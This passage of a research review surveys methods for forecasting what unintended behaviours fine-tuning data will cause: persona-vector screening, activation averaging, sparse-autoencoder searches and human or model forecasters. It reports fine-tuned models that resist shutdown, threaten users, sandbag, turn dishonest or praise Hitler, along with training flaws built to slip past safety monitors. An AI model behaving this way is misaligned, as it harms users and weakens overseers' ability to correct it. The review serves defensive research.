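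They also projected each dataset onto eight persona vectors using the original model. In every subject, the scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose with the level of wrongness, and the same three traits shifted most in the trained models. Ranking the five arithmetic datasets by these scores would therefore have placed the most harmful above the mildest. This is better evidence than a comparison of clean and flawed data, because all five datasets contained errors.

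The method failed on more realistic data. For each of 12 recent news events where the model strongly preferred the true outcome, the researchers produced two datasets that taught the same false outcome. For the "instructed" version, they told the model generating the data to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the "immersive" version, they described to that model a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They deleted these instructions from the data before training.

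The immersive version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. If the two versions were equally harmful, the immersive one would cause less misalignment for at least 11 facts about 0.3% of the time. Yet the two versions had similar persona vector scores on every trait, so the scores didn't indicate which would do more damage. The vectors did respond to the falsehood, since both versions scored higher on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than matching datasets with the true outcome. Two content filters had flagged at most about 2% of any of these false datasets.

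This result doesn't directly refute the projection difference, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a different baseline. They subtracted the score of a dataset that presented the true outcome in the same framing, rather than the score of the model's own answers, so that any effect of the framing alone would cancel out. The two false datasets differ in their framing, and Anthropic's baseline, which uses the model's own answers, might have preserved some of that difference. Repeating the comparison with that baseline would take little work, because the datasets and trained models already exist.

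The damage did track how strongly the model still represented the true outcome after training. Among the instructed datasets, this "surviving belief" had a correlation of 0.96 with the rate of misaligned answers on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Like the shift in activations, it can only be measured after training, so it can't forecast the damage. The model's initial belief can be measured beforehand, but it is the same for both versions of a fact, so it can't distinguish them.

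### Characters or just informative activations?

If the projection difference worked for every dataset, that might seem to show that quirks come from characters the model learned in pretraining, since the method uses vectors named after character traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this view. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector *b* to the activations. If *b* = α*v*, where *v* is a persona vector, then training on the data is equivalent to steering the model along *v*. On this view, a model that learns to delete files by force becomes malicious in general because moving along an existing "evil" direction is more efficient than learning the narrow task, and the projection difference estimates how far training will move the model along *v*.

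Anthropic's experiments with "preventative steering" provide some causal evidence. The researchers added the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. The models acquired less of the trait, apparently because they no longer had to shift in that direction to fit the data. If the models had been learning the trait in some unrelated way, adding the vector should have made little difference. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* found that the technique only partly suppressed the trait, so either the added vector was too weak or the models learned part of the trait in another way.

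However, a persona vector could predict these shifts without representing a character. To get a sycophancy vector, researchers compare flattering text with honest text, and the two differ in tone, vocabulary and content as well as in the kind of person who would write them. A model trained on text with certain features tends to produce more text with those features, so any decent summary of the features would predict the result of training.

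Activations would be useful for forecasting emergent misalignment whether the explanation is characters or similarity between representations, so a successful forecast would not favour characters over similarity. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies how fine-tuning data generalises by measuring how similar the original model's representations are, and examines whether the broad effect is surprising given those representations. If similarity is the explanation, training on bad medical advice could affect answers about money because the model already represents the two as similar.

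Comparing persona vectors with directions that describe something other than a character would be more informative. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four types of contrast, including persona and style. Persona comes first in one of its rankings, but style is within 2%, too close to separate the two, and the paper relies on a different measurement to distinguish them. The case for characters over style may therefore depend on the choice of measurement.

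*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the directions themselves come from. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, to compare four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to being an assistant. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

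This fits the character account better than a projection score does, because it identifies text the model could have learned the character from. But as with Claude's bliss, a match with pretraining text is weak evidence on its own. Testing the account would require pretraining a model without such stories and then repeating the harmful fine-tuning.

The two versions of the false news events provide another test of the account. The instructed data may have made the model play a liar, and the immersive data a misinformed person. That would explain the difference in misalignment, since a liar is more likely than a sincerely mistaken person to be dishonest in other ways. But the dishonesty vector should then have given the instructed data a clearly higher score, and it did not. Either the vector is too crude to distinguish lying from being wrong, or this is another explanation that fits only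 because the result is already known.

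## How well do other data-screening methods forecast side effects?

A developer who screens data with persona vectors has to choose the traits first, whereas Wang and colleagues start from the data. Their task, Data2Behavior, is to forecast what unintended behaviour will result from training a given model on a given dataset. To do this without changing the model's parameters, they run the model on the training examples before any fine-tuning and average its activations. They then add this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and count how often a behaviour appears.

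### Adding a dataset's average to the model

The calculation has three steps, and the first two apply at every layer of the model:

*h* = mean over training examples of the activation at the example's last token

*ã* = *a* + α · *h*

forecast = share of test answers that show the behaviour when the model runs on *ã*

Here *a* is the model's normal activation on a test question, and α sets the strength of the push. By the last token, the activations reflect the whole example, possibly including patterns too faint for a reader to notice. Their average serves as an estimate of what the model would learn from thousands of such examples.

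Wang and colleagues chose datasets whose bias is hard to see. To make the panda data, they instructed a model to love pandas and had it continue lists of numbers. Three other datasets contained short answers to everyday requests, biased toward New York City, the UK and Ronald Reagan respectively. People and language models filtered out anything related to the target. This setting is called subliminal learning, and attribution methods also perform poorly in it.

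The researchers then asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and counted the answers that named the target. For Qwen3-14B, one of their three models, the results were:

| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

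A keyword search and GPT-4o both found nothing in any of these datasets, even though GPT-4o's instructions explained subliminal learning and listed signs to look for. With a random vector added in place of the dataset's average, the model named each target in under 2% of answers, so the forecast increases don't come from just any disturbance.

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction, but a developer who read 22% would hardly expect a model that names him almost every time. The New York forecast has the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data with no planted bias also cut the New York rate, by 75 percentage points to 0.8%, so the fall was probably a side effect of this kind of fine-tuning. The method missed that drop, since it indicated no notable change for the ordinary data.

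The choice of strength, α, may explain both failures. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and took "the best result". Their appendix describes the rule as pushing as hard as possible while the model still writes coherently, so that the hidden tendency shows most. Someone can follow that rule without seeing how the trained model behaves, whereas choosing the result closest to the trained model would have fitted the forecasts to a known outcome. But the rule can't forecast a fall, because it looks for the strongest expression and a strength of zero already gives the starting rate. It also can't easily forecast a very large rise. In the Reagan tests, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense at a strength of about 3, and the rate never got much above 20%.

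The other two models were Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it. For Qwen, the panda forecast was 23.2%, but the true rate was 63.4%. The reported estimates for Gemma were closer.

### Forecasts of unsafe answers

Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to get round its safeguards. The rate before training was 40.75%. They used four datasets, two of harmless instructions and two of computer code:

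| Training data | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that touch on safety | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Instructions that don't | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% |

All four rates rose, as forecast, but the forecasts were off by an average of 4.0 percentage points. Assuming no change would have given an average error of 4.2 points, so the forecasts were little help in estimating the size of the effect.

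One result also casts doubt on what caused the forecast rise. When the researchers subtracted the average of the safety-related instructions, the unsafe rate rose to 48.0%, slightly higher than when they added it. Opposite pushes should not both reveal what the data teaches, so perhaps any moderate push along this line weakens the model's refusals. The instructions without safety topics gave a more sensible pattern. Adding their average raised the rate to 52.1%, and subtracting it at the same strength left the rate about where it started.

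Forecasting takes much less computing time than fine-tuning. A panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. Across the four comparisons, a forecast took between 10% and 27% as long as fine-tuning. Four examples from the Reagan dataset were enough to raise the forecast rate from 9.4% to 15.6%. However, every example in that dataset came from the biased model. Ordinary examples in a real dataset would dilute the average, and Wang and colleagues leave such mixtures to future work.

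### What a sycophancy screen would miss

Although the average itself describes no particular behaviour, the test does, so the developer has to know what kind of behaviour to test for. To forecast a liking for pandas, for example, someone has to ask about animals and count the answers that mention pandas.

Suppose OpenAI had used this method to test whether the fine-tuning data that contained goblins would cause sycophancy. Staff would have added the data's average to the model, shown the model weak poems and business plans, and counted the answers that praised them. An answer that correctly called a plan unworkable, and blamed "a goblin in the budget", would have counted as honest. The data would have passed, and that result might have been correct, because goblin metaphors needn't make a model more flattering. Adding screens for dishonesty, political bias and unsafe advice would not have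 helped, because each could have worked perfectly without detecting the goblin metaphors.

Staff could instead have asked the model a wide range of ordinary questions, with and without the added average, and read the answers for anything odd. They wouldn't have needed a list, but the method would have worked only if adding the average made the habit visible in the answers and a reader thought a few mentions of goblins were worth reporting. At OpenAI, the early increase hadn't looked alarming.

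### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire search a preference dataset for whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, in order to find behaviours that nobody has listed. Their main dataset was Dolci, OLMo 3's openly published post-training data, with about 260,000 pairs of answers. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which they had already fine-tuned on Dolci's example answers.

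The search relies on a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features. That is too many to inspect, so the researchers grouped features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters. They also sorted the pairs of answers into 512 topics. In this step they ignored which answer was the preferred one, because otherwise the topics would already contain the difference they were looking for. For each pair of answers and each cluster, they calculated:

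*u* = (features found only in the preferred answer − features found only in the rejected one) ÷ features in the cluster

For each combination of topic and cluster, the score is then:

Δ = mean of *u* within the topic − mean of *u* in the rest of the data

Suppose a cluster has ten features related to refusing. In one pair, three of them occur only in the preferred answer and one only in the rejected answer, so *u* is 0.2. If *u* averages 0.2 across medical questions but 0.05 elsewhere, Δ is 0.15, and the data seems to teach the model to refuse medical questions in particular. The researchers subtract the average for the rest of the data because preferred answers may, for example, be longer and so contain more features of every kind.

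A language model then describes each cluster, and a person looks through the highest-ranked combinations. A second version of the search starts by grouping prompts with similar features, then compares the preferred and rejected answers within each group. This helps to find behaviours confined to a particular kind of request.

### What they predicted and what training confirmed

All of this can be done before preference training. Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on the pairs, had it answer Dolci prompts before and after, and measured how much each cluster of features had changed. The first search's predictions explained about 90% of the variation in these changes (an R² of 0.9), and the second's explained 58%. The second search often concerns groups of prompts that make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too few to have a noticeable effect.

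An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a forecast from data alone, but it applies to prompts from the training dataset and covers hundreds of clusters at once, including common habits of formatting and tone. For a developer worried about a rare quirk, the figure of 0.58 is a more relevant measure of how well the search works.

The researchers also turned some of the differences into statements about behaviour. The first search turned up many pairs in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, which suggested that training would weaken the model's safeguards. It did: the trained model refused fewer harmful requests than before. The second search suggested four narrower habits:

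- agreeing with and praising users who propose speculative physics theories
- writing fan fiction on questionable themes
- recognising which published test a question comes from
- adding web links to answers on sensitive subjects, almost all of them invented

All four became more common after training. A standard screen would overlook the physics habit, for example. The model already scored high on general tests of sycophancy before preference training, which changed its scores only slightly. A developer relying on those tests would have concluded that this data had little effect on flattery.

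These are among the best forecasts so far of behaviours that nobody had listed beforehand, but they are weaker evidence than a dated list of predictions would be. Bhalla and colleagues present the habits as some of the most interesting and egregious results, and their main results don't include how many other suggestions they tested or how many failed. That number matters because four successes could easily be luck if they came from 200 tests, but would be remarkable if they came from five.

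### Changing what the model learns

If the search has found a real cause, stopping the model from learning the pattern should prevent the habit. Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to do this. In reward shaping, they subtract a penalty from the training reward:

new reward = old reward − λ · (how strongly the answer shows the unwanted pattern)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Putting a minus sign in front of it makes the same formula strengthen a wanted pattern. The researchers also removed suspicious examples or individual words, shifted the activations during training, and added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. The last method is meant to tie the behaviour to the request, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit.

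Reward shaping was the most consistent way to raise refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The four narrow habits were harder to prevent. Even the best intervention for each reduced it only modestly on average, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

One reason, judging by the fan fiction case, is that a forecast can be right about a behaviour even when the data that prompted it is only part of the cause. Preference training still strengthened the habit after the researchers filtered out the matching pairs, and they found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data. The preference data had apparently amplified something the model had already learned.

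Bhalla and colleagues also deliberately trained a model to use goblins as metaphors. They rewrote about 5% of the data in both stages of post-training to include these metaphors, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one set of tests. Reward shaping and other interventions greatly reduced the habit. But the researchers had built their goblin detector from examples of goblin answers, so the experiment shows only that a developer who already knows about a quirk can often block it during training.

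### Predicting changes in 265 values

Another way to depend less on a single named trait is to use a very long list. Researchers in a separate project tried to predict how training would change a model's ranking of 265 values, such as respect for intellectual property or a taste for luxury. They measured the rankings with nearly 44,000 questions, each setting two values against each other. For OLMo 3, most of the change came in supervised fine-tuning, which made the model safer, and preference training, which made it less safe. These safety effects agree with what Bhalla's team found.

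The researchers represented each training example by gradients, activations or a numerical summary of its text, and measured how closely the dataset's average aligned with each value. The predicted and actual changes mostly correlated better than chance, though the researchers called the results somewhat inconclusive. Activations worked better for preference training, and text summaries for supervised fine-tuning. For a dataset of faulty code, the text summaries failed because the text was about ordinary programming, but activations predicted the change in values moderately well.

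Much of this success may come from predicting whether the model will refuse more or fewer requests. Many of the values rise and fall together with that change, so anyone who predicts its direction correctly will get a large part of the ranking right without knowing anything specific about the other values.

The project also found a case where comparing preferred and rejected answers gives the wrong forecast. In one dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, yet training on it made OLMo 3 less safe. Suppose the model's own answers score 8 out of 10 for safety, the preferred answers 4 and the rejected answers 2. Comparing the two answers in each pair would predict a safer model, but imitating the preferred answers would lower the model's score. Comparing the data with the model's own answers, as the projection difference does, would have given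 some warning. Bhalla and colleagues also compare only the two answers in each pair, so their search could fail in the same way, although it seems to have worked well for Dolci.

A list of 265 values covers much more than a screen for sycophancy does, but it would not have included mentioning goblins either, because that is not a value.

### The cost of an open-ended search

Of these methods, only the search with a sparse autoencoder has proposed specific behaviours that nobody had named. It can do so because it tests 416,768 combinations of 814 clusters and 512 topics. If none of them reflected a real preference in the data, about 20,800 would still look significant at the usual 5% level.

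Bhalla and colleagues guard against chance by splitting the data in half and keeping only combinations whose effect has the same sign in both halves. That check alone is weak because two random effects agree in sign half the time, so around 208,000 meaningless combinations would pass. Their ranking is a stronger safeguard. It uses the smaller of the two effects, so a combination ranks near the top only if its effect is large in both halves. They also leave out clusters with fewer than ten features by default.

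Even a real difference in the data can be a false alarm, because the model may not learn it, or the new behaviour may be harmless or exactly what the developer wanted. Nobody has published a rate for such false alarms. To measure it, researchers could record the 100 highest-ranked suggestions before training and test them all afterwards. For Data2Behavior, Wang and colleagues report no false alarms in four checks on ordinary data, but they ignored shifts below a threshold that varied with the model and task, and they don't say what the thresholds were. The project on values ranks values against one another, so one always comes first, and it sets no level at which a developer should worry.

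The safeguards against false alarms could also have hidden the goblins. OpenAI found that one reward favoured creature words in about three quarters of the datasets it checked. If a preference is equally strong in every topic, subtracting the average for the rest of the data cancels it, and Δ is close to zero. A feature for a single word may also belong to a cluster too small to keep. A developer could avoid the cancellation by ranking the 814 clusters on the whole dataset instead of within each topic. At the 5% level, chance alone would then produce about 41 false leads instead of 20,800, few enough for a team to read through in an afternoon. But someone would still have to decide that a slight preference for fantasy creatures was worth investigating in data meant to be playful.

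## Can people or language models foresee side effects by reading the data?

The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment did not expect it. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security holes, and the model sometimes praised Hitler or gave dangerous advice when asked unrelated questions. Before publishing in February 2025, they surveyed researchers who didn't know about these results to find out whether anyone else would have expected them.

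Owain Evans, who leads the nonprofit Truthful AI and worked on the study, described the survey in a statement quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). Respondents read a long list that mixed the real experimental results with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

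Evans later told 80,000 Hours that it was "a little survey". He did not say in either account how many people took part or how they rated each result. If they found most of the list surprising, their answers would tell us little about this result in particular.

The design has two strengths. Respondents didn't know which results were real, so hindsight bias could not make the real ones look obvious. They also had an easier task than a real forecaster, who would have had to read the code and think of Hitler unprompted. If the outcome surprised them even when they were shown it, they would probably not have predicted it.

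The discoverers had not foreseen the effect either. Evans said in an interview with Filan (2025) that they had found it "in a way by accident". They had trained the model for a different project, on whether models can describe their own habits, and it rated itself as poorly aligned with human values. Jan Betley, the study's first author, wondered whether this was true and began asking the model open-ended questions. Evans was sceptical of the first answers because the training might have broken the model.

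Once the result was public, some people said they had expected it. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post from the time, collects several reactions. One commenter thought it fairly straightforward that a model trained to undermine people's interests in one domain would do so more broadly, and Evans replied by citing the survey. Another, Colin Fraser, said that he had predicted the result and was still surprised. According to the post, he had predicted that tampering with some of a model's preferences would affect others in unpredictable ways. That was correct, but it deserves little credit because so many outcomes would have fitted it. A third said that he would have expected a general loss of ability and a tendency to volunteer hacks when asked about code, which is a sensible guess from the data but doesn't include the main result.

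The survey covered a single study, which became famous because its result was so unexpected. The survey therefore doesn't show how well researchers foresee side effects in general.

### Guessing which behaviour a dataset causes

Ye and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, so the team used automated search to produce 6,575 small ones, many of which read like ordinary training data but make a model show a chosen behaviour more often. There were eight such behaviours:

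- encouraging self-harm
- treating drunk driving as normal
- threatening the user
- resisting being shut down
- answering as though it were the nineteenth century
- becoming upset when a user is hostile
- preferring academic careers to industry
- siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity

The link between data and behaviour can be hard to see. One dataset contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

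Twenty-five machine-learning researchers took part in the human study. The team excluded four who failed an attention check, in which the examples openly displayed the behaviour. The other 21 each made eight predictions, 168 in total, covering 64 of the datasets. For each dataset, they saw ten examples, could open all 150, and chose which of the eight behaviours the data would cause. They took a median of 2.6 minutes and opened more examples about a third of the time.

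| What counted as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the behaviour the dataset was built to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any of the eight behaviours it caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |

Ye and colleagues had planned to use the stricter scoring, which accepts only one of the eight answers, so a random guess succeeds 12.5% of the time. After the study, they found that many of the datasets cause several of the behaviours. A participant who chose "threatening the user" for a dataset built to cause resistance to shutdown might have been right about what the data does, but would be marked wrong under the strict scoring. Ye and colleagues therefore decided to accept any behaviour that the dataset caused. A random guess is then correct half the time, so the average dataset causes about four of the eight behaviours.

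Under both scorings, the researchers did slightly better than chance, by a margin that luck would not easily explain. Their results were about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score under the lenient scoring, and about a tenth of the way under the strict one. They were also reasonably aware of their limits, since their accuracy rose with their stated confidence and they described most of their answers as educated guesses.

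GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did far better, but the 86% overstates what it got from the data. It picked the intended behaviour 57% of the time. When it picked something else, it usually chose resistance to shutdown, which 67% of the 64 datasets cause. Suppose it had given that answer every time it missed the intended behaviour, whatever the data looked like, and that resistance to shutdown was as common among those datasets as among the rest. Its expected score would have been:

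57% + (43% × 67%) ≈ 86%

The model got this score, so the additional 29 points needn't reflect any understanding of the particular datasets. The 57% is better evidence of what the model could foresee.

Someone who ignored the data and always answered "resisting shutdown" would have scored 67% under the lenient scoring, four percentage points more than the human experts. The participants could not have known to do this, because nobody had told them how common each behaviour was, but it shows that 50% is a low baseline. Ye and colleagues suspect that resistance to shutdown is so common because the original model often answers questions about being shut down with disclaimers or stock refusals, and fine-tuning on any of their datasets makes it more willing to engage. If so, the behaviour is largely a side effect of fine-tuning in general, and a forecaster can learn to expect it without reading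 the data.

The 64 datasets ranged from easy to hard. Three language models had tried to identify each dataset's intended behaviour. Participants scored 24 points above chance on the datasets where all three models had succeeded, but only 5 points above chance where all three had failed. Data was also harder to judge when it looked more natural, that is, more like the real training data a developer is most likely to screen. Within each level of difficulty, participants beat chance by 22 points on the least natural dataset and by 7 on the most natural.

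Multiple choice makes the task easier in one respect, because every dataset caused at least one behaviour on the list. A developer has no such list and doesn't know whether there is a side effect to find. Ye and colleagues also ran a more open test, in which Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and proposed four possible side effects. At least one proposal bore some resemblance to the intended behaviour for 81% of the full collection.

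This is encouraging for anyone who wants to find a quirk nobody has named. However, a reader who always lists four misbehaviours will sometimes be right by luck, and most of the proposals must have described something other than the intended behaviour. To find out how useful the lists are, someone would have to train on each dataset and test all four proposals, then do the same for ordinary datasets with no known side effect.

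### How much of the effect is in the data?

Readers can predict a side effect from the data alone only if the data has much the same effect on different models. Ye and colleagues had found all their datasets using one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, so they also trained two Llama models and three larger Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour rose significantly in all five models. The share was 85% for the nineteenth-century persona and 55% for drunk driving.

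Those figures suggest that the side effects depend mostly on the data. But they include any significant rise, and many of the effects were modest, so two models could both be counted while misbehaving at very different rates. For example, someone who had read only the insecure code that caused emergent misalignment could not have forecast a rate that was right for every model trained on it. Evans told 80,000 Hours that weaker models, including some from the Qwen and Llama families, were much less affected than GPT-4o. The rate was far higher in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. He recalled it as roughly 60%, compared with 20% for GPT-4o on the same questions, though he told Filan that he wasn't sure of the exact number.

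The surprising effects were also less likely to carry over to other models. When the language models had correctly predicted a dataset's behaviour, that behaviour appeared in all five other models 84% of the time, compared with 53% when no language model had predicted it. Some datasets did not produce their side effect again when Ye and colleagues retrained on them. Evans described similar variation in emergent misalignment, where the same model trained twice on the same data can end up misaligned to different degrees.

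The lower transfer has at least two possible explanations. Subtle effects may depend on details of the small model that other models don't share, or some of the surprising effects may have been flukes. The team selected datasets from more than 9,000 candidates, and some could have met its minimum standard because of one lucky training run. Nobody could have predicted such an effect from the data, so it would have counted as surprising, and it would have tended to disappear in other models or on retraining. Repeating each training run several times would separate the two explanations.

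Even a perfect reader will make mistakes if the outcome varies from run to run. If a dataset causes a behaviour in 70% of training runs, the best yes-or-no forecast will be wrong 30% of the time. Forecasters should therefore give probabilities.

### Forecasting whether a failure will appear

In *Alignment Forecasting*, forecasters estimate the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will meaningfully increase a particular type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The paper has more than 5,000 of these questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure.

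Ten of the datasets contain answers with a particular flaw that was chosen so that a safety monitor would not detect it. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The remaining 16 come from two real post-training collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and flawed examples make up between 0% and 50% of the data.

To measure training's effects, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per type of failure, each with one misaligned option. They counted a failure as emerging if the model chose the misaligned options significantly more often than before training, and by a larger margin than harmless training would produce. The second condition guards against the problem with resistance to shutdown, which almost any of Ye's datasets might have increased.

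The test used 426 questions about the five most capable models. About 22% of the failures emerged, so a forecaster who always said "no" would have been right 78% of the time. The researchers therefore used AUROC, which is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

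| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to undergo the training | 0.448 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 17 leading models | 0.653 |
| Inkling, an open model, with no extra training | 0.553 |
| Inkling, trained on worked reasoning about past cases | 0.542 |
| Inkling, trained only on the outcomes of past cases | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four measurements | 0.785 |
| A simple formula combining the same four measurements | 0.801 |

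The leading models read 100 training examples, a description of the failure and some facts about the model, then estimated the probability that the failure would emerge. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done so well on Ye's datasets, was right 48.8% of the time on a version of the test in which half the failures emerged, about the same as random guessing.

Differences between the two tasks may explain this. In Ye's study, forecasters knew that the data caused at least one of eight quite distinct behaviours and had to say which. Here, forecasters had to judge whether a given failure would increase enough to count in a particular model. This seems to be harder than recognising the likely direction of a change. A reader may see that some data leans towards flattery without knowing whether 1,000 examples of it will change a model noticeably.

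The best method uses a language model to read the data but leaves the final estimate to a formula. An AI agent based on GPT-5 samples between 100 and 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on anything in them that might corrupt a model. A language model then scores how coherently the data pushes towards each type of failure. The formula, a logistic regression fitted to outcomes from weaker models and other datasets, combines four numbers:

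- the score for the failure in question
- the highest score for any failure
- how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs
- how often the model already picked the bad options before training

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula when it had the same four numbers, but its probabilities were much less accurate. The Brier score measures this. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for a failure that emerged and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. Someone who gave every case a probability of 22% would score:

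0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.17

The formula scored 0.134, about a fifth better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206, which is worse than always answering 22%, although nobody would have known that figure beforehand. Besides a good ranking, a developer deciding whether to reject a dataset needs usable probabilities, which the formula provides and the language model doesn't.

Of the two scores that come from reading the data, the formula relies almost entirely on the highest score for any failure, which reflects how bad the data looks overall. It gives much less weight to the score for the failure in question. This fits what we know about emergent misalignment, where narrow flaws have broad effects, and the highest score correlated strongly (0.79) with how many types of failure emerged. But it also means that the formula is less useful for predicting which failure to expect than its design suggests.

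As with persona vectors, the choice of datasets may also have helped, since part of the task was telling flawed data from clean data. The flawed examples had passed a safety monitor, which made them harder to distinguish. Still, we can't infer from a result of 0.801 on this collection how well the method would rank a developer's candidate datasets if all of them looked clean.

### Using forecasts to clean data

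A forecast can also help a developer decide which training examples to delete. In *Alignment Forecasting*, a language model reviewed the examples using the forecast and the reasoning behind it, removed those it judged harmful, and repeated this until no failure was forecast to exceed the level expected from harmless data. In a test mixture where half the examples were flawed, the model identified the flawed ones more accurately when it had the forecast, including examples of sandbagging, or deliberately poor work, which it had tended to overlook.

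The researchers then used the forecast to clean 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed content moderation, and trained four models on what remained. On the multiple-choice tests, this method added the least misalignment in three models and tied with a filter that had no forecast in the fourth. However, it did not consistently beat deleting the same number of examples at random. Deleting a random half of the data gave the worst result in three of the four models. The amount of data, or variation between training runs, therefore seems to affect misalignment too.

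The benefit of cleaning the data was even less clear in conversation. The researchers used Petri, an Anthropic tool for auditing a model's behaviour, on versions of GPT-4.1 trained on each dataset. Training on the uncleaned data raised the score for concerning behaviour by 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the cleaned data. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, and any reduction appeared only in the longest audits, which ran to 30 turns.

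One possible reason is that the formula learned from multiple-choice results. A model that picks a flattering option from a list of four won't necessarily flatter a user who shows it a business plan. If models often do one without the other, the forecasts are also less informative than the AUROC suggests, because the researchers scored them on multiple-choice results. Another possible reason is that the forecasts concern whole datasets, while filtering requires a decision about each example.

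All these results come from supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Post-training datasets can be hundreds of times larger, so an agent that samples 200 examples would see only a tiny fraction of the data. The researchers also haven't tested the method on reinforcement learning, where there is no finished set of answers to read before training, a problem that also limits persona vectors. If Anthropic used reinforcement learning for Claude Opus 4.7's business training, for example, a forecaster could have read only the exercises and the scoring rules beforehand.

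### Training a model to predict its own generalisation

A model could try to answer as it would after training on a dataset, instead of reading the dataset and reasoning about it. The easiest way to try this is to put some training examples in the prompt and ask an unrelated question. Language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt, so this might seem to be a substitute for fine-tuning that takes less compute.

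Putting the training examples in a model's prompt is a poor way to forecast the effects of fine-tuning when the questions differ from the examples, which is when side effects matter. Emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning but not when the same examples are only in the prompt. For example, if the examples contain bad career advice and the user asks about investing, a model with the examples in its prompt may still refuse to give unethical advice, while a copy fine-tuned on them tells the user to put everything into the stock market. A developer who relied on the prompt would wrongly conclude that the data was safe.

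In one project, researchers tried to train this error away. They took 100 subjects on which people seek advice, such as careers, education and finance, and wrote slightly harmful advice for each. The training then worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the advice for one subject.
2. Ask that copy questions about another subject and record its answers.
3. Show the original model a few of the examples from step 1, ask it the same questions, and train it to give the answers from step 2.

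They used 50 subjects for this and kept the other 50 for testing. If the method works, a developer can show examples from a new dataset to the finished forecaster and get the answers a model fine-tuned on that dataset would give, without fine-tuning one.

The researchers had a language model score each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100, then compared the forecaster's scores with those of the fine-tuned copies. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the forecasts were closer to the copies' scores than the untrained model's were. They were also more accurate than two averages of the real outcomes, one that ignored the subject of the training data and another that ignored the subject of the question, so the forecaster must have used information about both.

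The method failed with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, but there was hardly anything to predict, because the harmfulness of that model's answers depended almost entirely on the question rather than on the subject it was trained on.

Models don't seem to have much of this ability without training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, models did slightly worse than chance at predicting the effects of their own training, though they were also weaker than the other forecasters. Evans told Filan about a simpler test, in which researchers asked models to predict their own answers, such as whether they would continue a list of random digits with an odd or an even number. The models were very bad at this until the researchers fine-tuned them for it. Predicting how training will change those answers should be harder.

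Bad advice spreading from one subject to another is also one of the easier side effects to foresee, because someone who has heard of emergent misalignment could predict it without special training. The researchers therefore tried preferences with no explicit connection, such as dream jobs and ways of handling stress. A 14-billion-parameter model also forecast these fairly well, but many of the links were guessable. For instance, a model trained to want to be an artist tends to handle stress through creative activities.

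A harder example used old German names for places that are now in Poland, such as Danzig. After training on these, a model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and gave a German answer when asked for an aggressor. With the examples only in the prompt, the untrained model answered Ukraine and Russia. The trained forecaster answered Belgium and Montenegro, which were also wrong.

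The researchers wanted to test the method on side effects that people can't foresee, but could not reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters, which they suspected were too small. Ye's datasets produce such effects in a model of 1.7 billion parameters, so researchers could now run that test if they first retrain on each dataset to check that its effect recurs.

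## Have theories of where dispositions come from made predictions that came true?

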